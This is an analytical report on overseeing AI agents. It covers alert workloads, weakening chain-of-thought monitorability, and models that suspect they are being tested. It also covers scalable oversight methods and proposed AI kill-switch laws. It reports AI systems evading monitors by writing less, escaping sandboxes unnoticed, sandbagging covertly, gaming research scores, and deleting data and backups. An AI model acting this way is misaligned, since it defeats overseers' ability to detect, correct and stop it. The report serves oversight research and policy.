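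This is enough work for three or four people around the clock. If only three are on duty, they can review 36 alerts an hour while 42 arrive. After a day, about 146 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits four hours for review. That is longer than the three hours the agent in the earlier example needed to overwrite the backups.

A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time, which makes it hard to stay attentive. The share of alerts that are false rises as agents behave better. If only one action in a million were harmful, staff would still get about 1,000 false alarms a day and about one real case.

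The company can change the monitor's threshold or add a second monitor, as the table shows.

| Daily actions and type of monitor | Alerts for people | Real cases among them | Harmful actions missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, monitor as above | 1,010 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 84 |
| 1 million, stricter threshold (catches 80%, with 0.01% false alarms) | 108 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 million, second monitor passes on 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 59 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 5 |
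| 10 million, monitor as above | 10,100 | 95 | 5 | 841 |

Adding the second monitor removes 94% of the work if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, which may not be true of two similar models. Both changes also let more harmful actions through. AISI faced the same trade-off when it repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests to reduce false alarms, so it treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds. The last row shows that the work grows in proportion to the agents' activity, so a company that runs ten times as many agents needs ten times as many reviewers or a much better monitor.

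OpenAI's own figures are similar in size. Before releasing Astra, the company used it to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. The monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. At a million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 630 alerts, which would take 52 hours to review at five minutes each. The monitor also flagged about 7,400 of the replayed tasks at severity 1 or 2, which would have taken over 600 hours to review at the same pace. Ranking alerts by severity makes the work manageable, but a serious case that the monitor ranks too low may wait a long time for review.

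### Written reasoning is becoming less reliable

In May 2026 AISI published a report on how oversight could degrade, based partly on 25 expert interviews (summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

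One reason monitoring may fail is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI measures this with competition mathematics problems, graded by how long they would take a strong student. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found that Astra could solve 31-minute problems about half the time without written reasoning, compared with 3.6-minute problems for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gain may be spurious if Astra saw the problems in training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a broader set of tasks, gives a similar estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast by the same researchers, based on data up to April 2026, was about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Anyone who planned a monitoring system around that forecast had several fewer years to prepare than they expected.

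Models have also become better at controlling what they write. When AISI told Astra to follow a rule about the content or style of its reasoning, it did so in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were much worse at this over long stretches of reasoning. A model with this ability will not necessarily use it to hide anything. However, OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write less, which sometimes let it escape detection.

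The reasoning can also be incomplete or hard to read even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. AISI found that Astra writes in a compressed style, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding a patient's opinion to a medical question changed the model's answers, but the model justified them on other grounds in its reasoning. Most outsiders receive only a summary of the reasoning, and in AISI's long cybersecurity tests up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

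*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that reasoning monitors depend on five conditions. The model has to need written reasoning for complex work, the text has to be readable, it has to reflect the model's actual reasoning, the monitor has to catch the harm, and the text has to give the monitor more information than the actions alone. OpenAI's Astra has weakened the first three at once. Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns. None of the three companies publishes measurements for all five conditions.

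It is unclear whether the trend can be reversed. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that a new design lets Astra do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI is "quite confident" that design changes did not cause the increase in control over reasoning, and fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish what the model wrote. However, the increase coincided with the growing ability to work without written reasoning. If the two have the same cause, ordinary progress in capability may keep making the problem worse. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, reasoning monitors will very probably be unable to do what companies now need them to do.

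Less informative reasoning also makes good results harder to interpret. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI identified misalignment in those tasks by examining the models' reasoning. A model that writes less about its intentions would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Some of the improvement is probably real, because harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4% in simulated office work, where OpenAI counted what the models did.

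### Models that suspect a test

Pre-release tests are most informative if a model behaves the same way in testing as in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that models do. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

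A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, or changed its behaviour, but testers often cannot tell whether it has done either. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

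Bad behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. In AISI's cybersecurity simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task. A model that attacks only when it believes it is being tested would be dangerous whenever it made that mistake.

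More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI's replay started from real conversations, and Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. When the company excluded every task in which Astra or its predecessor showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than its predecessor. The company can exclude a task only if a model writes down its suspicion, so this comparison also becomes weaker as models write less.

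### What monitors still catch

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning still catch a lot. In OpenAI's tests where models were not told to hide anything, these monitors did substantially better on average than those that saw only actions. Most of Astra's decline came from its shorter reasoning, and its gap with GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed in several tests when both models wrote at length. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. A model probably still has to write down some of its reasoning when a harmful task requires a lot of it.

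OpenAI's internal experience is also encouraging. IT Brief Australia reports that over five months the company's monitor examined tens of millions of records of internal coding work and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others that they had not. That is a fairly easy test to pass, because employees report only what they notice, and cases that both they and the monitor missed are not counted. OpenAI has also said that the monitor would probably have caught the agents' activity in the July 2026 incident, but it was not running on that work.

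Combining several kinds of evidence helps detect misbehavior even when a model is trying to hide it. In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra could keep its reasoning free of clues when instructed to, but a monitor that also saw its actions caught every successful attack. In other tests, a few cases of sabotage got past even that monitor.

Monitoring actions alone is less reliable. AISI tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, ifeng reports, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost all escapes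 that required the most complex steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in its effectiveness will reverse by itself.

The weakest results were for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, the company's monitors missed most cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. A wrong answer doesn't break a rule or trigger an alert, so detecting sandbagging requires knowing that the model could have done better.

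## Judging work that humans cannot fully check

A company could record everything an agent does and still not know whether the work is any good. Suppose an agent rewrites 2,000 lines of a bank's payment software. A reviewer can read every line and see that the tests pass, but also has to work out what the code will do in situations the tests don't cover. That takes much of the skill needed to write the code. The problem grows as AI systems become more capable than their reviewers. A very capable system makes few simple mistakes, so most of its mistakes will be ones its reviewers can't recognise.

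### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

Checking work is often much easier than producing it. A sudoku may take 20 minutes to solve and one minute to check. Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case. A program such as Lean tests every step against fixed logical rules, so the author's cleverness or dishonesty makes no difference. People only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove.

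People may be able to verify a proof without understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so nobody needs to understand it to know that the theorem is true. But mathematicians need to understand it to build on its ideas. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz studied it closely with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and now probably understands it as well as anyone does, according to fellow theorist Scott Aaronson.

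No program can check a research plan in this way. People may learn only years later whether the plan was good, and they never see what a different one would have achieved. Programs can partly check a large code change. Tests can show that it gives the right output in known cases, but not that it has no hidden flaw or that people will be able to maintain it.

A right answer can be misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions to science problems that reach the answer by a shortcut. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, although the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so a program that looks for faulty steps detects shortcuts poorly, and only about 42% of the solutions it flags use one. AI judges can look for shortcuts directly, but they miss them in problems beyond their own ability.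 They also disagree. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

### Debate and AI critics

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a frontier company using such methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

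One of the best-known methods is debate, which works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question.
2. They argue for several rounds, and each can attack what the other said earlier.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or an AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the developer rewards the winner.

In a debate, the judge only has to recognise the flaw in a wrong answer once the other debater has pointed it out, rather than find it alone. Debate works if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

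In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of non-expert human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI that argued for one answer did not help. The result is encouraging, but the judges still got more than four in ten questions wrong with only two answers to choose from. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

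Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a serious limitation because a company judging millions of outputs would have to use AI judges for most of them.

Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, a second criticises the solution, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Models trained this way did less reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. However, Carro and colleagues cite another study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

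In a simpler method than a full debate, one AI answers, another writes a critique, and a judge decides whether to accept the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model wrote both the answers and the critiques, and the weaker one judged. The critiques helped in three of the pairs, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

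In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer, and even with a better critic, the judge provides no independent check if it simply believes the criticism. Both methods also assume that the AI systems really oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

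### Splitting the work into parts

Another approach is to break a task into pieces small enough to check. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants and combines their answers. The developer then trains a new model to give the combined answer directly. That model becomes the assistant for the next, harder set of questions.

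For the payment software, one assistant could check how the code rounds amounts, another could check who can approve a transfer, and a third could check what happens if the connection fails halfway. The reviewer would then read short reports instead of 2,000 lines of code. But some faults only appear when parts interact. If the reviewer splits the code into 100 parts, 4,950 pairs of parts might not fit together. The shortcut solutions above show a related weakness, since every step was correct but the work as a whole didn't meet the problem's requirements.

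Dishonest systems could make this worse with obfuscated arguments. These are long and persuasive but contain a flaw in one of their many steps, and even an honest opponent may be unable to find it. Elasky and colleagues mention newer forms of debate that aim to reduce the risk but did not test them.

### Chains of supervisors

If an AI system is too far beyond human abilities for any of these methods to work, people could try to supervise it in stages. They would supervise a slightly stronger model until they trusted it, then use it to help supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a version called recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which then help train still more capable ones.

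In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such chains would work. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured the gap between the two in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games out of eleven. They measured the models' general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

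| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the opponent put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These results are poor, even though they assume the best possible number of steps. Debate looks better only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

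These percentages are also quite uncertain. The models in the experiments ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a spread of only 274, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The opponents were deceptive because they were instructed to be. The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far stronger, both as overseers and as opponents. I would therefore put more weight on the differences between games than on the exact percentages.

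Greater general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but helped the opponent more in Backdoor Code. More of the faults that stronger opponents wrote there worked, though the opponents did not hide them any better.

### How many steps a chain should have

Every step in a chain of oversight has to succeed, so adding a step adds another chance of failure. But each step then covers a smaller gap in capability and is more likely to succeed. Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps depends on whether the overseer or its opponent wins when the two are equally capable. A longer chain can help a great deal if the overseer wins, but if the opponent wins, a single step is usually best, and its chance of success is low.

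For games in which both sides gain equally from general ability, they derive a formula for a chain of *n* equal steps:

p = (1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400))^(−n)

Here *D* is the total gap in points, and *h* is the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable. Take a gap of 1,200 points and an advantage of 600, both invented for illustration. The same reasoning also gives results for unequal steps:

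| Steps in the chain | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| Six steps of 200 points | 56% |
| Three steps of 400 points | 44% |
| Two steps of 200 points, then one of 800 | 20% |
| One step of 1,200 points | 3% |

A chain of seven steps works best, with a success rate of just under 57%. If the overseer has no advantage, even the best chain succeeds about 0.1% of the time.

The lower half of the table shows the effect of a sudden jump. A chain needs models of intermediate strength, and after a jump nobody has trained them. The company has only its old, trusted model and a new one that is 800 or 1,200 points stronger. It could try to rebuild the missing steps by training smaller models with the new method, but it would have to train and check each one before relying on the strongest model, which would be hard for a company racing its competitors.

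When growth is fast and smooth, there are still intermediate models, but people have less time to check each one and have to repeat the process more often. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how the risk accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each new round has a 5% chance of failing permanently, the chance that people are still in control falls to half after about 13.5 rounds. That takes almost seven years with a round every six months, but just over one year with a round every month.

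### AI research on supervising stronger models

AI systems can already do some of the research on these methods, which affects whether oversight can keep pace with capability. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. They measured success by how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels was recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

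Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

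The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For instance, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct. The researchers could at least test the methods on new data, because the problem had a numerical score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that such agents also reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, which were again measured with public benchmarks.

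This is good news for oversight research that a computer can score. It is much weaker evidence about problems where nobody knows how to measure success, including much of the work that people most need to judge. Wen and colleagues still needed far less time to check the agents' ideas than to come up with them themselves, but they expect harder-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward only results.

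### Twice the code, with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered staff to double output with AI. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), reached that target after ten months. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

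What happened to review is less reassuring:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes roughly tripled, and the number that received no human review rose about ninefold. Each reviewer handled twice as many changes and approved most of the additional ones without comment.

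The steady revert rate is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence that the code is sound, because developers revert only the faults they notice. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems. I think the study shows that a company can get by with much less human judgment on ordinary software, at least for some months. A deliberately hidden flaw would not show up in these figures until someone found it.

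Human review of AI code isn't always superficial. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. But it also cites a study in which many AI-written changes got no review.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, any release that depends on it would have to wait.

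Auditors could examine a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If staff fail to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they fail to understand only one in twenty, the same chance requires 90 audits. These audits would show whether people understand the work, but not necessarily whether the work is right. And once AI produces research that no expert can follow, the rule would stop that research.

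### Papers that their authors may not understand

Theoretical computer science has already adopted a similar test. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

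For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. Nobody has measured how many of the submissions AI wrote, and the organisers call the rules an experiment.

I find this the most telling of the three cases because checking should be easiest in mathematics. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but the committee must also decide which results matter and whether their authors can explain them, and it has no quick way to do that for 1,665 papers. The committee therefore limits how much people can submit and tests whether they understand their work. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

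## Deciding to stop: people, companies and governments

A correct warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it. On the morning of 1 August 2012, an automatic system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails about an error in the firm's order software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. The first went out about an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the software mistakenly bought and sold 397 million shares.

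Once staff noticed the trades, they searched for the cause while the software kept running. Someone had missed one of eight servers when installing an update, and old code on that server was producing the orders. The staff removed the new code from the other seven, which then made the same error. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the system after ten minutes would have saved about $360 million if the losses mounted evenly.

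People had even less time in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A joint report by two US regulators describes how a fund manager's program began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at 2:32 pm, adjusting its pace to trading volume but not to price. From 2:41 the price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic mechanism at the exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price recovered. The pause did not require anyone to understand the crash first, and the regulators did not publish their explanation until almost five months later.

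The Flash Crash also showed that stopping can do harm. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. With so many firms out of the market, some shares had almost no buyers and sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

### Over-trust, lost skill and false alarms

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, describes how automation can make human oversight harder. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave a person to handle whatever they could not automate. That person has to deal with the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a screen on which little happens. If a computer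 decides faster than people can, or weighs more factors, its operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators almost never practise taking over.

Studies with AI have found similar problems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

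Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within a few months, which is worrying for companies that expect engineers to take over from AI agents in an emergency.

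False alarms give people a better reason to hesitate. In the earlier monitoring example, about one alert in a hundred was real. If an employee halted work at each of the first 20 alerts, there would be an 82% chance that all 20 were false. Colleagues would then probably ask the employee to be more careful about stopping work, even though the next alert might be real.

### When to stop on a suspicion

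Suppose halting all of a company's agents for an hour costs $50,000. If one alert in a hundred is real, the company spends $5 million on halts for each real incident it catches. Halting at every alert is worthwhile only if an average incident would cost more than that. If the company can pause just the suspicious agent for $50, the threshold falls to $5,000. A cheap, narrow and reversible stop makes the decision much easier, as long as the problem is confined to one agent.

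Rules for uncertain cases also matter. OpenAI's staff pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). This is a good rule because staff can pause without proving that something is wrong or finding a manager willing to take the blame. But 30 minutes is long for a fast failure. Knight, at its average rate of loss, would have lost about $300 million in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

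The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a delay caused by understaffing would have the same effect as a favourable evaluation.

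### Google DeepMind's reliance on ordinary oversight

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on tests of the model and on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred that a misaligned AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no formal threat modelling, case studies or data to support the claim, and called it an intuitive analogy.

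The reviewers' counterexamples were Knight Capital and the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight's loss fell below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, while they cite an estimate of $2 billion or more for CrowdStrike in the UK alone. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls.

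The two cases refute the general claim but don't show how good DeepMind's own controls are. The company had not specified which oversight applied to internal use, or whether "internal" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model. They warned that over-reliance on AI could gradually weaken a company's defences, and that a later model might then exploit the weakness.

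### Who may order a stop

Developers can usually act first, because they run the systems and receive the alerts. They can also withdraw a released model, as happened with Claude models in June 2026. Governments have been seeking powers too, but the European one is the only government power in this table that is in force.

| Who would order the stop | Power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
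| European Commission, Article 93 of the AI Act | Require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| US homeland security secretary, AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| US commerce secretary, FRONTIER Act | Suspend a model's development or deployment if catastrophe is imminent | Introduced in July, since revised |
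| US Commerce Department, MONITOR Act | Refuse approval for a model's release | Proposed in the Senate |
| US Commerce Department, SAFE AI Act | Stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
| State of California | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Recommendation of 18 November |
| UK government | None proposed | Rejected calls for a kill switch in September |

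The Next Web reports that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used its power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about this. The power applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says the model behind the July 2026 intrusion was used only internally.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to companies whose AI systems took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if they offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut it down completely.

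The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of these:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
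- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model and its records, carry out the order and confirm compliance, which the department would then verify. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

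Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company whose model brought in more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The government could also sue, and a court order is probably a stronger threat than the fine to a company of that size.

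None of the bill's four triggers applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the July breach, which prompted the bill, began during a test with an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agent got out. It is less clear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Congress could easily fix both problems by covering internal models and stating that an escape ends the exemption.

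Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator John Kennedy was preparing another kill switch bill that month, but Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

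Three later bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, are stronger. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators had wanted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

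California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in an order to state agencies on 18 September 2026, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order led to the November recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Besides the shutdown power, they would let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors, but they don't yet give any official the authority to order a shutdown.

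### Legal time and technical time

Failures that take minutes and laws that take months can be compared directly:

| Event or procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database and backups | 9 seconds |
| Stock-index futures fall more than 5% in the Flash Crash | 4.5 minutes |
| OpenAI staff must pause an activity if an alert remains unexplained | 30 minutes |
| Knight Capital loses over $460 million | 45 minutes |
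| H.R. 9917: the secretary answers a company's petition | Up to 5 days |
| H.R. 9917: a company reports a covered incident | Up to 15 days |
| H.R. 9917: the department writes the shutdown rules | Up to 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| SAFE AI Act: most measures start | 18 months |

This comparison somewhat overstates how slow the law is, because creating a power takes much longer than using it. Once H.R. 9917's rules existed, the secretary could in principle order a shutdown within hours, but learning of the incident would take longer. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece from August 2026, says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. If a company noticed such an incident on the first day and used its full 15 days to report it, the government would hear about it well after it was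 over. A separate bill by Moran would require reports within seven days, which is still too long. To use a shutdown power in time, the government needs a first report within hours, even if the full report takes weeks.

The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act is a different kind of problem, because the models will change in the meantime. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, so even without acceleration it would be 16 times as high after 18 months. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could have the power to halt a model long before that work is done. The executive branch can move faster. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

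### Should governments hold the power?

One argument for government authority is that companies often bear only part of the harm their models do, so they have less incentive to prevent it. Another is that outsiders can't rely on companies to tell them what went wrong. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). OpenAI declined to give two members of Congress its logs of the July breach. H.R. 9917 would let the department subpoena such records.

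Another argument is that governments will intervene in an emergency anyway, and a law can make them follow known rules. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", as quoted in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act goes furthest in setting such rules. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency power, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of every order.

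Opponents fear abuse, and the wording of H.R. 9917 gives them some reason to. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, read literally, covers any case in which a system pursues an unintended goal, however small the consequences. OpenAI's monitor flagged about 0.06% of the replayed coding tasks as serious. With millions of real tasks, a secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a qualifying incident on any day. Defenders can reply that the order must be proportionate and that the company can go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. It would therefore be better to narrow the definition to goals whose pursuit threatens serious harm.

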